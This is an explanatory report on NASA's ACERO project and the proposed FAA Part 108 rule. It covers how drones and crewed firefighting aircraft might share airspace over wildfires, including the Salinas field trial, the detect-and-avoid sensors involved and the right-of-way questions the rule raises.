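Air tactical supervisors usually keep drones away from helicopters by sending them to different places or making them take turns. NASA wants drones and crewed aircraft to be able to work a fire at the same time, with every crew seeing where the others are. In 2023 it started the Advanced Capabilities for Emergency Response Operations (ACERO) project to develop tools for this. The project's main product so far is a suitcase-sized kit that NASA tested with live drones in California in March 2025.

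The kit is better at keeping drones away from each other than from helicopters. It shows drone crews where nearby helicopters are, but its software does not check the drones' flight plans against the helicopters' movements.

### What the kit contains

NASA began with a simpler kit for a single drone crew. The kit receives ADS-B position broadcasts from crewed aircraft and shows them on a tablet. *Incorporating UAS Traffic Management into Wildland Firefighting Operations* (Bakowski, Martin and colleagues, 2024) reports that crews used three of these kits at prescribed burns in the southeastern United States in 2022 and five at western wildfires that summer. The crews especially liked an alarm that sounds when an aircraft comes close, because it let them concentrate on flying. But they couldn't see other crews' drones on the tablet.

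The newer kit, the Portable Airspace Management System, connects the crews by exchanging data with other kits over radio. *Integration and Testing of a UAS Airspace Management System* (Bakowski, Martin and colleagues, 2025) describes a rugged case that holds the radio, an ADS-B receiver and a touchscreen computer. Small drones don't broadcast ADS-B, so the kit gets a drone's position through a cable from the drone's ground control station.

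The radios need a clear line of sight, which is hard to get in mountains, so a larger drone carries a relay radio and climbs until it can reach every kit. The kits don't need mobile phone coverage, but they can't share anything until the relay drone is high enough.

*Development of a Graphical User Interface* (Arbab, Brasil and colleagues, 2025) describes a map that shows every connected drone with its speed and height, the airspace each crew has reserved, the flight restriction and the edge of the fire. It also shows crewed aircraft that broadcast their positions. In the California trial, three drone crews and a person playing the air tactical supervisor each had a kit. A helicopter pilot without a kit or compatible software would have no display of the drones or their reserved airspace, although the pilot would be in the most danger in a collision.

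### Reserving a block of air

To reserve airspace, a drone crew draws a rectangle on the map and enters a lowest and highest altitude, a start time and a duration. The software then compares this block with every other drone's. Two blocks conflict only if they overlap in all four respects: east to west, north to south, in altitude and in time. For time, the test is:

*s₁ < e₂ and s₂ < e₁*

Here *s₁* and *e₁* are the start and end of the first reservation, and *s₂* and *e₂* are those of the second. The same test works for altitude and each horizontal direction.

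Suppose one crew has reserved the air from the ground to 400 feet between 14:00 and 14:30. A second crew requests the air from 300 to 700 feet over the same slope between 14:20 and 15:00. The two reservations would overlap by 100 feet for ten minutes, so the software prompts the second crew to change its plan. It could start ten minutes later or move to another slope.

Raising the bottom of the second block above 400 feet would also satisfy the software, but it might be a bad idea. Five wildfire drone pilots interviewed by Bakowski and colleagues did not want drones stacked above each other, because a failed drone could fall through the airspace below. They also wanted a gap between neighbouring blocks and rejected any overlap, even between drones that can exchange data directly.

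The software marks a flight plan as validated if it stays inside the flight restriction and doesn't conflict with another drone's plan. The crew still needs the supervisor's verbal approval before takeoff. If the drone leaves its block or stays up too long, an alarm sounds and its icon turns orange. The reservation closes when the drone lands.

A drone occupies only a tiny part of its block at any moment, so much of the reserved air goes unused. In *Dynamic Airspace Management for UAVs in Evolving Urban Environments*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026) simulated city drones that receive a new exclusive block at each time step, which should leave more room for others. Their method assumes that position data arrive reliably, but in NASA's trial they did not.

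### The Salinas trial

NASA (2025) held the trial from 17 to 26 March in the foothills of the Sierra de Salinas in Monterey County, where hills block radio signals between the valleys. Each run used three drones. Two were Alta X quadcopters, the model that lit the Blackberry burn in Montana. The third, which carried the relay radio, was either an FVR90 from Overwatch Aero or NASA's SuperVolo. Each drone had its own crew and flew as if lighting fires, within a simulated flight restriction 11 nautical miles square.

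The crews completed 11 runs averaging 74 minutes. They set up 40 reservations and flew 37 of them. To test the software, participants submitted 19 plans that overlapped another drone's and 20 that went outside the flight restriction. The software caught all 39, but comparing blocks of airspace is simple arithmetic once it has the right data.

Getting the data to everyone was harder. Bakowski and colleagues report that updates from other kits sometimes arrived late, and that some crewed aircraft that one kit picked up did not appear on the others. One participant complained that bad ADS-B information "creates uncertainty" and affects decisions. Another said it was dangerous not to know immediately that a drone had left its block. Bakowski and colleagues were still looking for the causes and don't say how long the delays lasted.

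In one test, crews submitted their plans before the relay drone took off, so each kit had only its own crew's plan. Two crews could have reserved the same block of airspace without any warning. The crews had to describe their blocks to the supervisor by radio, as they would have without the kit.

Participants rated the display highly, including for keeping track of nearby crewed aircraft. These ratings don't show that the map was complete, because participants may not have known if a helicopter was missing from it. NASA staff also set up the equipment for the participants, but a fire crew would have to do this itself.

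The trial can't show whether the kit prevents collisions, because a mission commander and visual observers were also keeping the aircraft apart. NASA does not describe any crewed firefighting aircraft taking part. The closest was an optionally piloted Joby Aviation plane, about the size of a Cessna Caravan, which flew over the site and exchanged its position and flight plan with the kit.

### When a helicopter enters the block

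Reserving a block of airspace keeps out only the other drones in the system. If a helicopter needs the space, the drone's crew still has to give way.

The earlier kit lets a crew draw two alarm rings around its block, for example a yellow one at five miles and a red one at three. The newer kit didn't have these rings at Salinas, and participants asked for them. Suppose NASA adds them. A quadcopter is working 60 metres up and 500 metres from its launch site, and a helicopter that broadcasts its position is flying straight toward the block at 100 knots.

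1. **0 seconds.** The helicopter crosses the yellow ring and the alarm sounds. The crew checks its height and speed on the map and watches which way it goes.
2. **63 seconds.** It crosses the red ring, still heading for the block.
3. **73 seconds.** The pilot has taken ten seconds to decide, and tells the drone to return at 10 metres per second.
4. **123 seconds.** The drone reaches its launch site and descends at 3 metres per second.
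5. **143 seconds.** It lands. The pilot radios the supervisor, and the reservation closes.
6. **156 seconds.** The helicopter enters the empty block.

The drone lands 13 seconds before the helicopter arrives. If the crew received the helicopter's position 20 seconds late, the drone would still be in the air when the helicopter arrived.

The distance at which the alarm has to sound is:

*D = v × (t_data + t_decide + t_return + t_land)*

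Here *v* is the aircraft's speed, *t_data* is the delay in the position data, and the other times are how long the pilot takes to decide and how long the drone takes to fly back and land. In this example those three add up to 80 seconds.

| Approaching aircraft | Alarm distance with no data delay | With a 20-second delay |
|---|---|---|
| Helicopter at 100 knots | 2.6 miles | 3.2 miles |
| Airtanker at 235 knots | 6.0 miles | 7.5 miles |

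Even the yellow ring is too close for the airtanker. One interviewed drone pilot wanted a first alert when an aircraft was between half a mile and a mile from the block. A helicopter at 100 knots covers a mile in 31 seconds, which is barely enough time to decide what to do and land the drone where it is, and far too little to fly it home.

Larger rings give more warning but are less useful at a busy fire. Helicopters refilling at a nearby lake might stay inside a five-mile ring all day, so the crew would soon ignore the alarm or turn it off. Where helicopters work this close, the supervisor has to agree on a boundary with both crews before the drone takes off.

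### Aircraft missing from the map

A helicopter may not appear on the map if its ADS-B transmitter is faulty or a ridge blocks its signal. Sharing data helps when a ridge is in the way, because a kit in the next valley may receive the signal. This makes the failure to share some traffic at Salinas especially important.

Sharing also depends heavily on the relay drone. According to the interviewed pilots, a large drone climbs in a spiral inside a cylinder of air two miles wide, and everyone else must stay out of that cylinder from the ground to the top of the flight restriction. The supervisor therefore has to clear this airspace by voice before the crews can coordinate digitally. If the relay drone breaks down or has to land, the kits lose contact with each other, perhaps while the other drones are still flying. A second relay drone would help but would add another aircraft over the fire.

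None of this equipment would have revealed the camera drone that hit the Super Scooper. Federal rules require many drones to broadcast their identity and position through a separate system, Remote ID, but Aerospace America (2025) reports that many operators don't comply.

A shared map could still shorten some groundings. If a helicopter pilot reports a quadcopter exactly where the map shows an agency drone, the supervisor can probably keep everyone flying, but if the map shows nothing there, the supervisor has to assume it's an intruder. This works only if the positions are current. A drone flying at 10 metres per second moves 200 metres in 20 seconds, so a late update could lead the supervisor to mistake an agency drone for an intruder or miss an intruder near an agency drone.

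### The supervisor's workload

*Advanced Capabilities for Emergency Response Operations*, a set of NASA slides presented by Sultan (2024), describes current methods of managing the air over fires as mostly manual and high workload. The kit could reduce that work by rejecting conflicting drone plans before they reach the supervisor, but the supervisor would still have to compare each remaining plan with what the helicopters and airtankers are doing.

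At Salinas, the stand-in supervisor had a light workload of about three reservations an hour. If ten drones worked at a large fire and each needed a new block of airspace every half hour, the supervisor would receive 20 requests an hour. At a minute each, these would take a third of the supervisor's time, which is also needed for directing airtankers.

Longer reservations would reduce the number of requests but close more airspace to other aircraft, which the interviewed pilots wanted to avoid. An assistant could approve the drones' requests instead, but then two people would be assigning the same airspace and would have to keep each other informed. Either arrangement needs to be tested with a realistic number of crewed aircraft, because a trial with three drones is too small to establish when a supervisor becomes overloaded.

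### Operation Fire Swarm 2

A demonstration in Texas came closer to mixing drones with a crewed aircraft. In August 2025, a group of companies and the University of North Texas flew autonomous search drones and a crewed helicopter near Fort Worth in Operation Fire Swarm 2. *Fire Swarm 2* (Magill, 2025) describes about five missions over two and a half days. Nobody lit a fire, because it could have started a wildfire in the August heat.

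The drones searched for the imaginary fire while software on the ground planned routes to several ponds. The helicopter stood in for a water-dropping drone. As it approached, it received the latest target position directly from a search drone, and the software cleared its path. One of the two planned helicopters broke down, so the organisers replaced it with a simulated one.

This system plans a route for each aircraft, including the helicopter, whereas crews at Salinas reserved blocks of airspace for drones and only watched for crewed aircraft. Planning every route could make much better use of the air between a fire and a lake, where helicopters repeat the same trip all day. But it can also fail more easily, because a pilot may leave the route to avoid smoke or help a ground crew, and the software then has to move the drones in time.

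The organisers called the operation fully autonomous, but the helicopter had a crew, so the term fits the planning and coordination better. Magill gives no figures for how closely the aircraft kept to their routes or how near they came to each other. Because only one helicopter was real, the demonstration also couldn't test whether the software keeps two helicopters apart at the same pond.

### NASA's safety-monitoring demonstrator

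ACERO's software raises an alarm once a drone has left its block. A separate NASA project, System-Wide Safety, is working on ways to detect problems earlier. *In-time aviation safety management systems for increasingly autonomous wildland firefighting operations* (Neogi, 2025) presents the project's idea of monitoring flights continuously, estimating whether the risk is rising, and acting before an accident.

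Suppose a drone's navigation is failing and the wind is carrying it toward the edge of its block, 300 metres away, at 5 metres per second. A boundary alarm would sound after a minute. A monitor that detected the growing navigation error could warn the crew while the drone was still well inside the block, leaving them most of that minute to bring it down. If it gave too many false warnings, though, crews would ignore it.

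The wildfire demonstrator is the first of four planned. According to Aerospace America, work on it began in fiscal 2023, and one for hurricane relief is due in fiscal 2027. The magazine describes the wildfire demonstrator's aims but gives no results showing how often it detects a real problem.

### Plans and money

NASA planned ACERO in four stages, according to Sultan. The Salinas trial completed the first in fiscal 2025. The second, due in fiscal 2027, covers sharing information over longer distances, and Arbab and colleagues say the next phase will also address the network delays. The third, in 2028, covers carrying supplies. The fourth, in 2030, covers dropping water or retardant from remotely piloted aircraft in poor visibility.

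It is hard to tell from public information how much progress NASA has made since Salinas. In March 2026, the newest item on its *Advanced Capabilities for Emergency Response Operations (ACERO) News* page was still about the trial a year earlier. NASA was planning more field demonstrations with industry and fire agencies.

Budget cuts could slow the later stages. ACERO is part of NASA's aeronautics programme, which had $935 million before the Trump administration proposed cutting $346 million for fiscal 2026, according to Aerospace America. Congress restored the money, but the administration then asked for only $609.5 million for fiscal 2027, Warwick reports in *NASA Budget Cuts Focus Aeronautics On Flight Research*. These totals don't show how much ACERO would get.

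The House of Representatives passed a bill supporting the project on 23 February 2026. The *Advanced Capabilities for Emergency Response Operations Act* (2026), as printed in the Congressional Record, directs NASA to continue the research and report on it every year through 2030. It doesn't specify an amount of funding, although Bill Sponsor's *ACERO Act* page lists $15 million for fiscal 2026. In April the bill was with a Senate committee, according to The Lobby News' *ACERO Act* page. If the Senate hasn't passed it when this Congress ends in early January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

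### Sharing the air or taking turns

Much of the benefit NASA hopes for comes from flying drones when crewed aircraft can't fly, which doesn't necessarily require the two to share airspace. Keven Gambold, who runs the company that managed Fire Swarm 2, calls this the "second shift". Crewed aircraft fight the fire by day, and drones take over for about eight hours at night.

Taking turns like this is simple and removes most of the collision risk. Drone crews were already lighting ridge tops at night on the Pine Gulch Fire in 2020, nearly five years before the Salinas trial. The main drawback is the handover, which loses an hour of flying a day if agencies leave the air empty for half an hour at dusk and again at dawn. Sharing the air could recover that hour and let drones work through the day too, but by day they would be flying among the helicopters. For a job that can wait until dark, taking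 turns seems clearly better.

A timetable for sharing airspace works less well in smoke, which may ground helicopters in one valley but not the next and can clear with little warning. If the supervisor reserves the smoky valley for drones until noon and the air clears at ten, helicopters lose two hours or the drones have to leave early. A shared map would let the supervisor see which drones are still flying and reopen the valley to helicopters as soon as they land.

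Some crewed helicopters also fly at night. A drone crew relying only on the timetable would not expect one, but a crew with a kit would get some warning if the helicopter broadcasts its position.

Several drones working at night also need a coordinator when no air tactical supervisor is flying. NASA intends the kit to let a person do that job from the ground. This is probably the kit's best early use, because nearly all the other aircraft would be drones whose crews had joined the network, so a late update would be less likely to kill a pilot.

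## The proposed federal rule for drones flown out of sight

Before a drone crew can ask an air tactical supervisor for clearance, it needs the FAA's permission to fly. FAA rules normally require pilots to keep their drones in sight, which seriously limits departments like Aspen's that want to attack remote fires. In August 2025 the FAA proposed regulations, called Part 108, to make flying out of sight routine. The proposal would also require some crewed aircraft to give way to drones.

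Part 108 is not yet in force. Congress gave the FAA until 7 December 2026, 16 months after the proposal's publication, to issue a final rule. The White House's Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs had been reviewing the final text since 10 July (Ryan, *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*, 2026). The deadline passed without a rule, and the review was still under way on 8 December (Ryan, *FAA Misses Congressional Deadline for Part 108 Rule*, 2026). The final text is not public and may differ from the proposal.

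### How a fire crew gets permission now

The simplest way to fly legally is under Part 107, the ordinary rule for drones under 55 pounds. The pilot must hold an FAA certificate, keep the drone in sight, watch for other traffic and give way to every other aircraft. Agencies and companies can both use Part 107, and it is enough for a crew that maps a slope from the opposite ridge.

To fly a drone out of sight under Part 107, an operator needs a waiver and has to explain how it will detect and avoid other aircraft. The FAA had approved over 1,000 of these waivers by December 2025, according to *Transforming Aviation* (2026), a report from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. Drones of 55 pounds or more need an exemption, like the one Seneca holds for its foam-spraying drones.

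A public agency can instead fly its drones as government aircraft under Part 91, the general flight rules, with an FAA certificate of authorisation that sets out where and how they may fly.

None of these permissions by itself lets a drone into a flight restriction over a fire. The FAA has a fast approval process for emergencies, and a notice from the U.S. Department of Transportation describes the form the FAA uses to decide whether a drone may enter restricted airspace for work such as search and rescue. Applicants must already hold a Part 107 pilot certificate or a certificate of authorisation, so a volunteer without either can't use the process to help at a fire.

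### Drones and operators under Part 108

The FAA's *BVLOS Fact Sheet* describes a proposed rule for drones that weigh up to 1,320 pounds with their load and fly no higher than 400 feet. The drones could deliver packages, spray crops, survey land or do public safety work. Manufacturers would test them against industry standards instead of seeking a traditional airworthiness certificate.

Seneca's proposed 450-pound drone would fit within the weight limit. FireSwarm's drone could carry its full 880-pound load only if the aircraft and its fuel weighed no more than 440 pounds. The Black Hawk is far too heavy, and the relay drone in NASA's trial has to fly too high.

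Operators would need FAA approval for the area where they plan to fly, and would have to launch from sites chosen in advance where they can control access. A fire station easily meets the launch-site requirement, but a mapping crew that picks a new stretch of road each morning as the fire moves might not.

Lower-risk operators would need a permit. Those with larger fleets or with heavier or faster drones would need a certificate, which involves a closer FAA review, a training programme and a formal system for managing safety. Certified operators would have an operations supervisor, who is responsible for overall safety, and flight coordinators, who watch the flights and intervene if necessary. Neither role would require a pilot's certificate. At a federal fire today, by contrast, a drone pilot must complete a course and a task book before working unsupervised.

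This is supervised autonomy, with less room for a person to steer. Industry groups and many operators objected that coordinators would only give high-level commands through the software, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2025). This may be safer for deliveries, because someone who rarely steers a drone is unlikely to do it well in an emergency. But at a fire, a coordinator might be able to order a drone home but not steer it around smoke that the software failed to recognise. CAL FIRE, which flies its drones mainly by hand, would have to change how it works.

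The proposed limits on working hours would also be awkward for wildfire work. The National Agricultural Aviation Association's *FAA Releases Proposed Rule for Drone BVLOS Operations* (2025) lists a maximum of 14 hours a day and 50 hours a week. Someone working 12-hour shifts at a fire would reach the weekly limit two hours into the fifth shift.

Fire agencies could avoid these limits by staying outside Part 108. The proposal doesn't cover flights under Part 107 or Part 91, according to DLA Piper's *FAA proposes comprehensive BVLOS UAS regulatory framework* (2025). But drone associations warned that the FAA would stop issuing new Part 107 waivers for flying out of sight. An agency could still use its own certificate, while a contractor that had relied on waivers would probably have to move to Part 108.

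The proposed rule would require operators to report the hours each drone flew, along with unplanned landings, lost links and losses of control. This would help with a recurring problem in the crash records, because the FAA could then calculate failure rates for each model. Fire agencies could use those rates only if the FAA published them.

### Who would have to give way

Traditionally, the aircraft that can manoeuvre more easily gives way. A plane gives way to a balloon, for example, because a balloon can't steer. Small drones are very manoeuvrable, and under Part 107 they yield to all other aircraft.

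Part 108 would reverse that order for the drones it covers. FAA's *Normalizing Unmanned Aircraft Systems Beyond Visual Line of Sight Operations* (2026) explains that a drone would have the right of way over a crewed aircraft unless the crewed aircraft was:

- broadcasting its position with ADS-B Out or an approved alternative
- in Class B or Class C airspace, which surrounds busy airports
- taking off or landing at an airport or heliport
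- over a Category 5 area, the most densely populated kind

The FAA calls some areas shielded, such as the air within 50 feet of a power line, railway, bridge or pipeline. According to the National Agricultural Aviation Association, drones there would have priority even over aircraft that were broadcasting.

The FAA considered requiring all crewed aircraft below 500 feet to carry ADS-B Out so that drones could detect them, but decided against proposing it because of the cost and burden. Instead, it proposed requiring drones to carry sensors that can detect aircraft that don't broadcast, but only in Class B and C airspace and Category 5 areas. Elsewhere, the pilot of an aircraft that doesn't broadcast would have to avoid the drone.

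Pilots can't yield to a drone they don't see. The Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association (AOPA, 2025) cites a 2017 Embry-Riddle Aeronautical University study that estimated the chance of a pilot spotting a small drone while flying at 60 to 160 knots. The chance was far below 50% in every case, and well under 10% for the sizes that hobbyists fly. A firefighting pilot looking through smoke for power lines would probably do no better.

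AOPA also argues that drone operators, as the newcomers, should pay for better sensors. At least 17,000 American aircraft have no electrical system to power ADS-B Out. The FAA wants a cheap portable transmitter for them, but AOPA doubted that one would be widely available before the rule took effect. A coalition that includes the United Aerial Firefighters Association wants crewed aircraft to have the right of way everywhere.

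The proposal could still reduce collisions if it persuaded more pilots to broadcast their position. Suppose the rule cut the share of low-flying aircraft that don't broadcast from 20% to 5%. Drones would then meet a quarter as many of these aircraft, even if no pilot ever saw a drone and moved aside. But if pilots didn't buy transmitters, the rule would mainly change who was to blame for a collision.

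FAA Administrator Bryan Bedford gave the Palisades collision as a reason for the proposed rule, according to FLYING's *Breaking Down the BVLOS Drone Proposal*. The collision is a weak example because Akemann was already breaking the rules when he lost sight of his drone in closed airspace, and a new permit system for professional operators would not have stopped him.

More than half of the roughly 3,100 comments on the proposal discussed the right of way. The FAA held two listening sessions on 6 January 2026 and reopened the comment period for 14 days from 28 January. Its seven new questions were mostly about portable transmitters, including whether they should warn a pilot when they stop working. Without a warning, a pilot whose transmitter failed could lose the right of way and not know it. The FAA did not ask whether drones should ever have priority over people. It may have intended to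 keep that part of the proposal, but commenters had also already given many answers to that question.

### Whether the right of way would apply over a fire

The FAA's list of exceptions does not mention wildfires. Whether a drone would have priority over a firefighting helicopter therefore depends on whether the FAA has closed the airspace and which rules the drone is flying under.

The right of way matters only when both aircraft are allowed in the same airspace. Part 108 operators would have to check for flight restrictions along their routes, and the FAA's summaries include no general exemption from those restrictions. A delivery drone would therefore have to stay out of the closed airspace over a fire.

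A Part 108 drone hired by a fire agency could legally fly inside the fire's restricted airspace. Under the proposed rule, it would have priority over a helicopter that wasn't broadcasting its position, but the air tactical supervisor could still order it to land because it would be there under the direction of the official in charge. A Forest Service crew flying a drone under Part 107 would still have to give way to every helicopter.

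The proposal would matter more before a restriction is in place. Suppose a power company is inspecting a line with a Part 108 drone when a tree knocks the line down and starts a fire. A helicopter arrives 20 minutes later, in remote country with no flight restriction yet:

| What the helicopter is doing | Who would give way |
|---|---|
| Flying toward the fire while broadcasting | The drone |
| Flying toward the fire without broadcasting | The helicopter |
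| Filling its bucket at a lake without broadcasting | The helicopter |
| Passing within 50 feet of the power line while broadcasting | The helicopter |

The lake is neither an airport nor a heliport, and AOPA complained that the proposal didn't make clear whether other landing sites would count. The same uncertainty applies to a temporary helicopter base in a field. Helicopter pilots normally keep well away from power lines, so they should rarely enter the shielded area, but a pilot in smoke may have little choice.

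Federal rules generally don't require ADS-B Out on a helicopter working close to the ground away from busy airports. Fire agencies could require it on every aircraft they hire, which would solve most of the right-of-way problem. Police helicopters are harder to cover because the FAA can let them switch off their transmitters for sensitive missions. If a ridge blocks a helicopter's broadcast, the helicopter has the right of way but the drone can't detect it.

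### How a drone detects other aircraft

Detecting an aircraft and avoiding it are separate jobs. Many systems only warn the operator, who then has to move the drone. Others also steer the drone away by themselves. GAO compared four ways of detecting aircraft:

| Sensor | How it works | Main weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| ADS-B In | Receives positions that other aircraft broadcast | Misses silent aircraft, and hills block the signal |
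| Camera | Looks for aircraft from the drone or from the ground | Confuses aircraft with birds, and clouds get in the way |
| Microphones | Recognise the sound of engines and propellers | Wind and traffic noise interfere |
| Ground radar | Bounces radio waves off aircraft | Short range, and hard to move |

Most waivers rely on ADS-B In. Drone companies told GAO that it works from miles away and gives an aircraft's speed and position. But the Department of Transportation does not consider ADS-B reliable enough on its own, partly because it depends on satellite navigation, which can fail or be jammed.

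Fires make the other sensors less useful too. Smoke, like cloud, hides aircraft from ordinary cameras. Microphones work best in quiet, remote places, and the noise of helicopters already over a fire makes it hard to pick out another. Sound also takes nearly three seconds to travel a kilometre, and a helicopter at 100 knots moves 150 metres in that time. Radar works at night, but a crew that moves with the fire would have to keep setting it up again.

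Government tests found that a portable transmitter's position in the cockpit, its orientation and the aircraft's structure all weaken its signal, and that the losses multiply. If each of the three halved the signal's power, an eighth would be left. Range is proportional to the square root of power, so a device that should reach five miles would reach about 1.8. A drone crew would then have 55 seconds' warning of a helicopter flying at 100 knots, instead of more than two and a half minutes. The crew in the earlier NASA example needed 80 seconds to bring its drone back and land it.

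Pilots' groups want drones to carry ADS-B In plus a sensor that can detect aircraft that aren't broadcasting their position. Drone companies reply that extra equipment makes a drone heavier and a collision worse. This is true, but the effect can be small. Adding a one-kilogram sensor to a ten-kilogram drone raises its impact energy by 10% at the same speed. If harm rises in proportion to energy, the sensor reduces total harm if it prevents more than about 9% of collisions.

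### Why helicopter pilots can't see the drones

Small drones don't appear on a helicopter's ADS-B display because the FAA generally prohibits them from transmitting ADS-B signals. Large numbers of them could overload the frequencies that crewed aircraft use. Many drones broadcast Remote ID, but it is no substitute for ADS-B. One researcher told GAO that some approved beacons can be received far enough away for a pilot to avoid the drone, while others have only a fraction of that range.

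The FAA wants a new technology that would let drones and crewed aircraft exchange positions. GAO found that the agency had not set clear roles or technical milestones for developing it. FAA officials said they had few resources for the work and had put them into the Part 108 rule and waivers. GAO recommended a plan with roles, costs and milestones, and the Department of Transportation agreed. In its planning documents, the FAA expects the first parts of a shared system around 2035, so helicopter crews may not have the technology for many fire seasons.

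Part 108 would not solve the problem either. The EAA (2025), an association of recreational pilots, points out that the rule's proposed traffic management service keeps drones apart from each other and isn't compatible with air traffic control systems. Small agencies might also be unable to join. Day, writing for Autonomy Global, warns that without money for equipment and data connections, many public safety agencies' drones would not show up in the system.

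The FAA can authorise individual drones to transmit ADS-B, which might be enough at a fire. The FAA is concerned that very large numbers of drones would overload the frequencies, but ten agency drones over one fire seem unlikely to do so. Their positions would appear on the displays that some crewed aircraft already have, although pilots flying low have limited time to look at a screen.

### The risk ratio

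Engineers often measure a detect-and-avoid system by its risk ratio:

*R = near-collisions with the system ÷ near-collisions without it*

A ratio of 1 means the system makes no difference, and lower is better. Suppose engineers simulate 1,000 encounters and 100 of them end in a near-collision when the drone does nothing. With the system on, the drone avoids 92 of those but causes two new ones by turning into the path of an aircraft that would otherwise have missed it. That leaves ten near-collisions, so *R* is 10 ÷ 100, or 0.10.

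The risk ratio doesn't measure how often drones and aircraft meet. If the system led an agency to fly drones near helicopters 20 times as often, a risk ratio of 0.10 would still mean twice as many near-collisions as before.

In *DAA for an Autonomous Delivery Drone* (Callari, Kamon and colleagues, 2026), Amazon's drone delivery company simulated 10,000 encounters between its MK30 drone and crewed aircraft. The drone used its onboard sensors to detect an aircraft less than a kilometre away, then moved up to 30 metres off its route and returned after about 20 seconds. An encounter counted as a collision if the aircraft came within seven metres horizontally and 3.5 metres vertically of the drone, or within 17.5 metres for a balloon.

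They compared two ways of choosing which way the drone should move. The first steers it directly away from the point where the other aircraft will probably pass. That point is uncertain because a camera measures direction much better than distance, and most of the uncertainty lies in the plane that contains both aircraft's directions of travel. The second method therefore moves the drone at right angles to that plane, so it climbs or descends if both aircraft are flying level.

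| Crewed aircraft | Collisions with no avoidance | Steering away from the predicted point | Steering away from the plane |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balloons | 566 | 1 | 1 |
| Helicopters | 234 | 38 | 16 |
| Planes | 118 | 22 | 12 |
| Ultralights | 62 | 20 | 5 |
| All | 980 | 81 | 34 |

The second method's overall risk ratio is 34 ÷ 980, or 0.035, but slow balloons account for more than half of the original collisions, and the drone avoided nearly all of those. The ratio is 0.08 without balloons and 0.07 for helicopters. These ratios would still be a large improvement over a drone that can't detect silent aircraft.

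These figures probably don't carry over to a wildfire. Callari and colleagues generated the aircraft's paths from models of ordinary traffic, and the drone's predictions were based on each aircraft flying straight at a constant speed. A helicopter shuttling between a lake and a fire turns repeatedly. The method also assumes the drone is cruising, whereas a foam-spraying drone hovers.

The drone may also have less room to move. When the researchers halved the vertical room to 15 metres, the method that had done better did worse, with a ratio of 0.127 compared with 0.088 for the other. A drone spraying from 20 feet above the ground has almost no room to descend, and a helicopter may be working just above the drone's assigned block.

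Firefighting helicopters also take up more space than the simulation allows for. The simulation counts a miss if a helicopter passes 12 metres above a drone, but the Black Hawk at Hesperia carried its bucket on a 40-foot line, so on such a pass the bucket would have been at the drone's height. When the drone can't tell which side of the plane the aircraft will pass, it usually descends, which could put it in the bucket's path. Wildfire tests would need to count the bucket and line as part of the helicopter.

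### Canada and Europe

Canada began allowing routine drone flights out of the pilot's sight in November 2025. The rules cover drones of up to 150 kilograms in uncontrolled airspace, mostly away from populated areas, and require the pilot to hold a special certificate. Drones must give way to crewed aircraft whether or not those aircraft are broadcasting their position.

In the European Union, flying out of sight usually requires an authorisation from the national aviation authority, based on a risk assessment. In designated drone zones called U-space, crewed aircraft that air traffic control isn't managing must make their positions available electronically, but the EU doesn't give drones priority over aircraft that don't do so. The EU's common aviation rules generally exclude state firefighting flights, so the rules for a fire service's own drones can differ between countries.

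Canada also deals more directly with new fires. The Canadian Aviation Regulations prohibit unauthorised aircraft from flying below 3,000 feet over a forest fire or within five nautical miles of one, even without a notice closing the airspace. In the power line example, the company's drone would have to leave when the fire started, before any helicopter arrived. Its operator would still need to know about the fire, so a call from a dispatcher to the power company would help in either country.
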